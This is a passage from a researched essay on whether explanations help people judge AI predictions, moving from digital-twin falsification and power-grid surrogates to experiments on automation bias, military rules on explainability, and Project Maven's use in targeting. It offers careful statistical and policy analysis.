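Often nobody can run experiments, and the only evidence is a record of what people chose to do and what followed. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) examines what such records can establish about a digital twin, a simulation meant to predict how a real process responds to actions. The paper calls a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real ones.

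As with any causal claim, observational data can't establish this without further assumptions. It would be enough if the choices were randomised, if all the confounders were recorded, or if past measurements and the current action fully determined the next outcome, as they may in some engineering systems.

Records can still refute a twin if its prediction falls outside the range they allow. The method for calculating this range goes back to the economist Charles Manski, and we can apply it to the earlier repair records. Half of the 100 stations had a crew, and their outages averaged 5.6 days. Suppose we also know that every outage lasts between 2 and 10 days. If every station had a crew, the other half would average between 2 and 10 days, so the overall average must lie between 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.8 days and 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.8 days.

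| Policy | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew at every station | 3.8 days | 7.8 days | 4 days |
| No crews | 3.3 days | 7.3 days | 7 days |

The limits rule out a simulator that predicts 3 days with crews everywhere, whatever the dispatchers' reasons were, but not one that predicts 5.6 days, even though the true answer is 4 days. Crews could help or hurt within these limits, which allow anything from a saving of 3.5 days to an extra 4.5 days.

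Comparing the simulator directly with the records would be misleading. Stations that had a crew averaged 5.6 days, so the wrong simulator would match that average exactly and a correct one would appear to be off by 1.6 days.

The limits are narrow only if many people took the action in question, and few people follow any particular sequence of actions. Cornish and colleagues therefore derive limits for more specific groups, such as patients whose blood pressure stayed in a given range during treatment. A larger share of a well-chosen group may have received the sequence being tested.

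Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, over the first four hours of intensive care. Each hour had 25 possible dose combinations, which makes 390,625 possible sequences. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 bodily quantities, then tested these hypotheses on the remaining patients, correcting for the large number of tests.

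They refuted 85 hypotheses spread over nine quantities. These four had a clear direction of error:

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Refuted | Pulse's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 | too low |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 | too high |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | too low |
| Glucose in the blood | 96 | 5 | too high |

With Manski's original limits, which ignore measurements taken during treatment, the test refuted only 21 of 690 hypotheses. The misleading comparison described above also occurred in the real results. The test refuted Pulse in one group of patients where its bicarbonate level was fairly close to the recorded average, but not in another group where the gap was larger.

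A developer can use these results to decide what to fix, but the results don't measure how wrong Pulse is overall. The hypotheses that survived are not confirmed, because many limits are too wide to catch an error. The test also assumes that future patients resemble those in the records.

### Power-grid outages, where a simulator can check every re-run

Grid operators need to know in advance whether losing any one component would overload another. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States and checks more than 10,000 possible outages every five minutes. For each outage, a program solves the equations for how power flows through the grid. According to Bahi, a graph surrogate can reduce an overnight study to near real time.

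A surrogate model predicts the effect of an outage through a counterfactual re-run with one edge removed. Unlike a counterfactual prediction in biology, this one can be checked by anyone who runs the solver again.

Operators also have a strong simple baseline, a table of factors giving the share of one line's flow that would move to another when the first is lost. If line A carries 60 megawatts, line B carries 40, and the factor is 0.3, losing A puts 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58 megawatts on B. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) notes that these factors can't accurately capture voltage problems or energy losses. A surrogate should therefore predict flows more accurately than the factors do or provide useful information about voltages.

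*A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) tests a surrogate model on 100 random line outages in a standard test grid with 118 connection points. The surrogate ran on the altered grids without retraining and lost some accuracy, which the paper calls a graceful decline. Its error also rose in a separate, harder test with loads at 120–150% of normal. These loads were within the training range of 0 to 200%, although the paper describes them as unseen.

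Which outages a model is trained on can matter a great deal. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) presents a model that predicts the cheapest safe way to run a grid. Without training on outages, it was accurate for a majority of them, and adding a small set of high-impact outages to the training made it more robust. A majority isn't enough for an operator, because even a model that was accurate for 95% of 10,000 outages would be inaccurate for 500, possibly including the dangerous ones.

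Larger changes are harder still to predict. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) calls generalisation to larger graphs an open challenge and says that models trained on small graphs perform worse on larger or rearranged ones. *PhyPro-FM* (2026), however, says that recent foundation models from Microsoft and IBM perform robustly across grids of various sizes and layouts.

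All these errors are measured against a solver, not a real grid. Suppose the surrogate predicts 96 megawatts on a line after an outage, the solver calculates 100, and the real line would carry 112 because the solver's record of demand is out of date. The surrogate's error is 4 megawatts against the solver and 16 against the real line. Better training can remove the first 4 but not the other 12. The solver can also be unreliable under extreme load. According to the paper on the hybrid method, the method's correction step can move voltage angles further from the solver's answer, and the solver's answer may be the unphysical one.

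A sensible way to use such a surrogate is to flag suspicious outages with it and then run the solver on those. The solver corrects false alarms but never checks outages that the surrogate wrongly classifies as safe. Developers therefore need to report how many dangerous outages the surrogate misses, as well as its average error.

### Conditions for trusting a re-run

These cases suggest five conditions for relying on a re-run as a forecast of what a change would do.

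1. The training data include the intervention or close relatives of it. The evidence is a list of the choices in the data, how often each occurs and in what kinds of cases. If the data are records rather than experiments or simulations, developers must also explain how people made the choices and meet the conditions that causal theory sets.

2. The test holds out whole interventions. If an experiment measures 1,000 cells for each perturbed gene, a random split puts some cells from every perturbation into training, and the test never poses a new question. Developers should report errors separately for seen interventions, unseen interventions and new settings. They should also score the predicted *change*. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), all the models could approximate a cell's overall expression after a perturbation, most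 of which is the same as before it. Their correlations with the actual change were modest on the hardest dataset. Meng reports no such test of the strike model's re-runs.

3. The model beats simple baselines. Suitable ones are no change, the average effect of past interventions, the sum of separate effects, and the measured result of the same intervention in the most similar known case. The metric must give a clearly better score to a near-perfect prediction, such as a repeat of the experiment, than to an uninformative one. It must also penalise invented effects.

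4. The uncertainty is calibrated. If a model gives 80% intervals for the effects of 100 held-out interventions, about 80 of the intervals should contain the measured effect, and anything from about 72 to 88 would be consistent with that. With only ten interventions, six hits could easily come from good intervals or bad ones. An uncertainty score that is higher for worse predictions, like the one in GEARS, helps to rank them but doesn't show how large the errors will be.

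5. Somebody has checked the simulator against the world. The best evidence is the measured results of real interventions that played no part in building or tuning the simulator. If these don't exist, records of past choices can refute some of its predictions by Cornish and colleagues' method, but surviving that test is weak support when the limits are wide. Without a check of this kind, a surrogate with excellent test results supports claims only about its simulator.

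## Experiments on people who are shown explanations

A commander can still misread a re-run that meets all five conditions. An unfaithful explanation can help people, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to show it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they decide.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Development teams built explainable models and interfaces, and the programme also studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as AI systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. A 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, describes the goal as helping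 users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI. The later wording omits "appropriately", which matters because an explanation that increases trust in a bad recommendation does harm.

### Why more trust is not enough

People who take advice from software can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying on the software more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it despite evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) mentions the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to that paper, the ship's combat system had correctly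 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, each for one of two options, and anyone who rejects a recommendation takes the other option. The table compares an explanation that makes people accept more of both good and bad advice with one that helps them tell good advice from bad.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if 80 recommendations are right | Correct decisions if 50 are right |
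|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 | 50 |
| First explanation | 90% | 90% | 74 | 50 |
| Second explanation | 80% | 30% | 78 | 75 |
| Always obeying | 100% | 100% | 80 | 50 |

When the software is right 80 times, the first explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 62 to 74, even though people follow 18 wrong recommendations instead of 14. The gain comes entirely from people following the software more often, and it disappears on a new type of case where the software is right only half the time. The second explanation still helps there.

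Always obeying gives the highest score in the 80-right column, but it means acting on all 20 wrong recommendations, compared with 6 under the second explanation. That matters a great deal if a wrong recommendation leads to an unjustified strike. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and count separately how often people follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists 13 studies that recorded over-reliance and 8 that recorded under-reliance.

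### Combined results from hundreds of comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

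| Experiments | Effect sizes | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | People with AI, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| With confidence scores | 101 | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| Without confidence scores | 269 | −0.29 | +0.66 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
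| People better than AI | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with AI advice than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a statistically significant difference, and the team suggests that researchers pay less attention to them.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered much more. In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI alone also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software.

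Researchers chose which experiments would include explanations. If they tended to add them to harder tasks, the comparison between experiments with and without explanations would be confounded in the same way as the repair records. The results also vary widely between experiments, so an average near zero could combine cases where explanations helped with cases where they did harm.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a newer meta-analysis, finds that people do better with explained AI advice than with no support, but that the explanations add little to the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

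### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

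Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, because good advice should correct wrong answers. Participants also had little basis for judging the advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds and guessing would give 2.5.

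In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted wrong advice separately, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from what they saw.

Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated by a statistical model are 8.3% and 18.2%. The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. This adjustment matters because the cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice rounds right against 52%, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves can check the advice.

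Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably misleading. They say they kept only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which left 1,592 civilian trials and 516 cadet trials. But the easier rounds contained only about 1,580 and 520 trials with AI advice of any kind. The 45% therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

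Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). For civilians the description made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers randomised the description separately from whether the advice was right, so one was no guide to the other. Trusting a tested system more is sensible only if the tests measured accuracy, and the audit that Meng reports for the strike model measured repeatability instead.

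Neither experiment showed participants an explanation, so they are evidence about reliance on AI in general.

### Officers and other professionals

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to Meng's intended use. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explainable features reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

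Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, and that more detailed information removed this gap. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

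This result is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve targeting, because willingness to approve a strike measures acceptance of the recommendation, not its quality. The gap could close because participants recognised sound recommendations, or because they approved more recommendations of every kind. The added detail may also have been useful as intelligence about the target, whether or not it explained how the software reached its recommendation.

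Other military research measures only attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using descriptions of AI systems with varying features. Officers trusted a system more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. The survey did not test whether officers could tell when a system was wrong.

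Experiments in civilian work show that people can like an explanation or a confidence score even when it is not useful. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The study suggests that they were reading the explanation instead of checking the plan.

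*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on decisions about breast cancer. High confidence scores from the software raised their trust but also led them to rely on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the software.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions with AI advice. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them. The difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of up to about 6.6 percentage points. The experiment also counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a clear drop would not have shown that people caught more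 errors.

### Where explanations did help

Some explanation formats have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a system that first shows physical therapists an analysis of the individual patient. The therapist then corrects the features the AI relied on, and the AI makes a new assessment. Therapists and the AI together were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the analysis from the benefit of correcting it, but therapists would find it hard to make corrections without seeing the analysis.

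Explanations can also help people decide which tasks to hand over to an AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their own field, were rewarded for performance, and could delegate each prediction to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. An attention map, by contrast, covers only a single prediction.

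*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. It adds that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that designs that make people check the output independently protect best against automation bias. According to the same review, explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

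In the most convincing of these cases, people could compare the explanation with their own knowledge. A therapist can examine the patient, but a planner can't inspect a buried facility to check whether an attention weight of 0.40 is right. The planner could check a re-run against the original simulation, so an interface that allowed this would probably help more than a clearer map.

Meng's explanations could be tested on people fairly simply. Planners would estimate delays for simulated strikes whose outcomes the researchers know, and some of the model's predictions would be deliberately wrong. One group would see only the prediction. The other three would each see the prediction and one explanation, either the attention map, a map with shuffled weights, or a re-run. If the shuffled map worked as well as the real one, the benefit would not come from the weights. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance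 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses another design, which reveals information in stages to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

Such a test needs many wrong predictions. If planners followed 18% of them without an explanation and 9% with one, researchers would need about 225 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

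### What laboratory tasks leave out

In the aircraft experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. A military is unlikely to field a system that inaccurate, and better systems may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may stop checking, and a ten-round experiment can't reproduce that.

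A limit of 7 or 10 seconds for looking at a picture is also only mild time pressure. The cadets' whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody could die from a wrong answer. Staff in a real operation may be tired, with a commander waiting and other targets in the queue. They might skip the explanation, or read it instead of the intelligence, as the nurse-scheduling results suggest. An experiment that gives people time to study an explanation can't show which would happen.

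The aircraft experiments also measured only what people do with a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues point out that they could not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software fails to raise an alarm. They add that a military's procedures could instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case an officer's good judgement would make little difference.

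Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile even if it lowers average performance, provided they prevent rare but very serious mistakes. An experiment with a few dozen decisions per person will contain few cases where such a mistake could occur.

Laboratory participants also work on problems with known answers, so they can find out when they were wrong and learn when to trust an explanation. A planner who used Meng's model for the June 2025 strike would not have had this feedback, because the second campaign began before anyone had established how long the first delay would last.

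## What military rules and legal reviews ask of an explanation

Meng cited NIST publications on computer security to support the claim that the strike model is transparent. Other texts govern military AI. Several of them mention explanation, but none defines it precisely enough to check a system against the definition. Most of their detailed requirements are about testing.

### American rules

The main US text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the harm an unintended attack could do. The directive's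 glossary does not define "explainable".

Read literally, this requires staff to be able to explain the technology and its data. An engineer who can describe how the team trained a network might meet that requirement even if nobody can explain why the network flagged a particular vehicle.

The directive also incorporates five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation. It also requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An attention map provides none of this, and Meng's two conflicting accounts of where the delay labels came from would be a bigger problem under this principle than a missing attention map.

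Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, they check for realistic testing, trained operators, an understandable interface, consistency with the ethical principles and a completed legal review. Explainability is not a separate item on the list. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals but still need testing and a legal review.

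The directive binds the department's own staff, and only for weapon systems. A weapon that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator counts as semi-autonomous. A planning tool like Meng's probably falls outside the directive.

The wording may also have changed. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline fell around September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version.

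The memorandum gives some idea of the direction of US policy. It requires all AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each of these words. Reliability, for example, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum neither defines nor requires explainability. A system that nobody can explain could meet all four requirements if it performs well in tests and its operators can direct and correct it.

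### British rules

Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It has a wider scope than the US directive and includes decision support, such as software that develops courses of action. A British version of Meng's model would therefore have to comply with it.

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Understanding is compulsory, but most of the specific advice on explanations is only recommended:

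| Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| The relevant people appropriately understand the system and its outputs | Explanations suit the needs of each group |
| Teams work out how much each group needs to understand | Models give appropriate explanations of their outputs and measures of uncertainty |
| Teams set performance targets and demonstrate that the system meets them | Designers apply principles of explainability to the interface |
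| Tests cover the whole intended operating range, including realistic edge cases | An expert makes extra checks when the output supports a risky decision |

JSP 936's reason is that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain a learned system's individual decisions in terms that people understand. It continues: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." This matches the ministry's 2022 policy. *Laying the Groundwork* describes that policy as the source of the principles that JSP 936 turns into detailed directives. A passage reproduced in *The UK's AI Principles* calls absolute transparency about each system "neither desirable nor practicable".

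Some of the compulsory rules would expose weaknesses in Meng's paper that have nothing to do with explanation. Teams must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where all data came from. Meng doesn't say how the cases were split.

JSP 936 allows some flexibility in its "must" requirements, though. Its cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't meet a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The document is also ministry policy rather than an Act of Parliament.

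### International texts

NATO comes closest to a definition. Under "explainability and traceability", one of the six principles it adopted in 2021, AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent, but the principle does not specify how much understanding is appropriate. The NATO principles are political commitments, as are the statements from the summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

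UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced any rules. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a text. They concern weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, so an eventual agreement may not apply to software that advises a human decision-maker.

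Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, binds the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, treats an effort to comply with this article as the minimum for any military acting in good faith. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. Article 36 does not mention explanations. It applies to new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and it is debatable whether advisory software is any of these.

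### Four uses for an explanation

These texts rarely distinguish between the people who might want an explanation. Testers, lawyers, commanders and investigators have different questions and need evidence for different claims.

| Purpose | Claims that matter | What an attention map offers | What a re-run offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and acceptance | World and user, plus the model when something goes wrong | A hint about where to look, if the map is faithful | Proof of what changes the output |
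| Legal review | World and user | Almost nothing | A forecast that still needs checking against real results |
| Commander's judgement | World, for this target at this time | Almost nothing | The same, and only if the inputs are current |
| Investigation | Model, world and user | A record of what the operator saw, if somebody saved it | A firm answer about the model, if somebody saved the model and its inputs |

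**Testing and acceptance.** Testers need to know how often the system is wrong in realistic conditions and how well operators work with it. Maps and re-runs measure neither, but both can help testers find out why a system fails. For example, a British government tender on Contracts Finder proposes repurposing explanation methods to find the inputs on which image-recognition software is most vulnerable. If the system learned from a simulator, testers also need evidence that the simulator is accurate.

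A lawyer conducting a legal review of a weapon needs to know whether forces can aim it at military targets and limit its effects in the circumstances where they plan to use it. This depends on measured errors and on limits to where and how forces will use the weapon. If its lawful use depends on an operator catching mistakes, the lawyer also needs evidence that operators do catch them. Displaying an explanation doesn't provide that evidence, because people can like an explanation without making better decisions.

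Three rules matter most for a commander's judgement. Distinction permits attacks only on military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce harm to civilians.

A map of which components influenced a prediction doesn't show who is near the target. A re-run of Meng's model could affect the judgement of proportionality, because the predicted delay would be part of the advantage the commander expects. But using the re-run this way assumes that its prediction holds in the real world, and Meng's consistency loss may have shrunk the predicted difference between two options. If it did, and the option with the longer delay also put more civilians at risk, the commander would weigh that added risk against too small a difference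 in delay.

Re-runs are most useful in investigations after an attack. An investigator who has the exact version of the model, the original inputs and the settings can run the case again with a sharper picture to see whether the blur changed the output. Confounding doesn't matter in this test, because the question is about how the program behaves. But the re-run can't show whether the operator would have stopped the attack after seeing a different output. For that, investigators need to know what was on the screen, what other information the operator had and how long there was to decide.

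JSP 936 helps by requiring teams to control and record every version of the data that influences an AI system's output. The American requirement for "auditable" technologies also suggests keeping such records. If a military kept only the final map, investigators would have no way to check it.

### A vehicle flagged as military

Suppose a program labels vehicles in aerial photographs as military or civilian. It labels a truck as military with a score of 0.94, and a reviewer wants to know how much weight to give that result.

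A heat map colours the parts of the picture that an explanation method ranks as important. Here it highlights a crane behind the cab. Armies use trucks with cranes to recover damaged vehicles, so the highlight looks sensible, but civilian breakdown services use them too. The map also may not show what the program relied on.

A removal test can check whether the output depended on the crane. When the reviewer blurs the crane, the score falls to 0.35, whereas blurring random patches of the same size leaves it at 0.91 on average. This is good evidence of dependence, although a truck with a blurred patch may be unlike anything in the training data. The result isn't evidence that the truck is military.

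The record of inputs shows that the photograph is six hours old and came from a camera that the testers never used. The truck may have left, and another vehicle may be in its place. The heat map and the removal test would look the same regardless of the photograph's age.

The measured error rate comes from a test on 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The program flagged 95% of the military ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the civilian ones. That sounds reassuring, but suppose the forces use it in a town where only 1% of vehicles are military:

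| | In the test | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 20 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 32% |

The program is no worse in the town than in the test, yet two thirds of its flags there are wrong because the town has many more civilian vehicles that it can wrongly flag. A reviewer who knows only that 98% of flags were correct in the test will trust the program far too much. The score of 0.94 may mislead in the same way if it reflects the mix of vehicles in the training data.

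The removal test becomes more useful when the testers follow it up. Once they know that the program relies on cranes, they can check the test results for civilian trucks that have one. Suppose the program wrongly flagged 10 of 40 such trucks, an error rate of 25%, compared with about 1% for the other 960 civilian vehicles. With only 40 trucks, the true rate could be from about 13% to 41%, but it is clearly much higher than the overall rate of 2%. The explanation helped the testers find a problem that they could not see from the overall rate.

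### Explanation or tested reliability

Wood notes that both the US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treat explainability as a factor in responsible use. In 2021, the ICRC went further and recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Explaining a weapon's effects is different from explaining each step of a network's calculation.

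The legal case for explanations begins with the law's requirement for judgements about particular people and objects. Under the Additional Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. An error rate describes a whole group of cases, so a commander may not be able to tell from it whether there is reason to doubt a particular one. An explanation showing that the flag depends on a crane could help the commander decide. Someone who has to answer for an attack also needs reasons that a court or an investigator can examine, and the fact that the system is usually right is a weak reason.

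Wood argues that explainability matters much less to the people who use weapons than to those who design and repair them. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles, for instance, home in on radio signals from radar stations. Users need to know when such a weapon will and won't work, but they don't need an engineer's understanding of why. Wood extends this argument to opaque systems by comparing them with animals in combat roles. A handler can learn to predict an animal's behaviour and respond to it without a full explanation. Wood also warns that an explanation may make users less careful by giving the impression that the system is unlikely to make mistakes.

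JSP 936 mostly supports Wood's side. Where AI replaces human planning, the policy allows developers to argue that the risk is no greater than it was when people did the planning. That is a test of results, and a system could pass it without any explanation.

Tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of. If the program made no mistakes on 3,000 civilian vehicles, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to 100 false flags among 100,000 vehicles. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. If the program relies on cranes, an army can take them off its trucks, and the old error rate no longer applies. Knowing *why* a system works helps people predict *when* it will stop working, so Wood's distinction between the two is less sharp than it first appears.

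Even so, the argument for requiring reliability first is stronger. An unreliable system doesn't become lawful to use because it can produce an explanation, and an explanation helps a commander only if it is faithful and the commander can check it against other evidence. In the truck example, a fresh photograph would help more than a better heat map. The case for explanations is strongest in testing and investigation, where people have time to check them.

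Limits on use can also reduce errors without an explanation. Wood assumes that militaries acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if they miss more real targets. Suppose that raising the score needed for a flag cuts the share of civilian vehicles flagged from 2% to 0.2%, and the share of military vehicles flagged from 95% to 70%. In the town, the program would then flag about 20 civilian vehicles instead of 198, and 78% of its flags would be correct instead of 32%. It would also miss 30 of the 100 military vehicles instead of 5. Because more than a fifth of its flags would still be wrong, operators would need other evidence before treating a flagged vehicle as a target.

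## What the record of AI-assisted targeting shows about explanations

The truck in the last example is invented. The public evidence about software that forces have used in war consists of official statements, accounts from unnamed officials, and investigations by journalists and campaign groups, and very little of it is about explanations.

### Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video and other images. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines such detections with other intelligence on one screen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the first use of Maven's software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

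An explanation of a detection may reveal little, as one early case shows. In 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

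The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, the mistake was to treat the men inside as a threat. A perfectly faithful explanation would have highlighted the vehicle's outline in the picture. To find the mistake, an investigator would need the video and a record of why the commander thought the vehicle was hostile.

By 2026 Maven did much more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Air Force Times goes further, describing Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven, as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both reports can be true,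 because software can rank targets it did not create.

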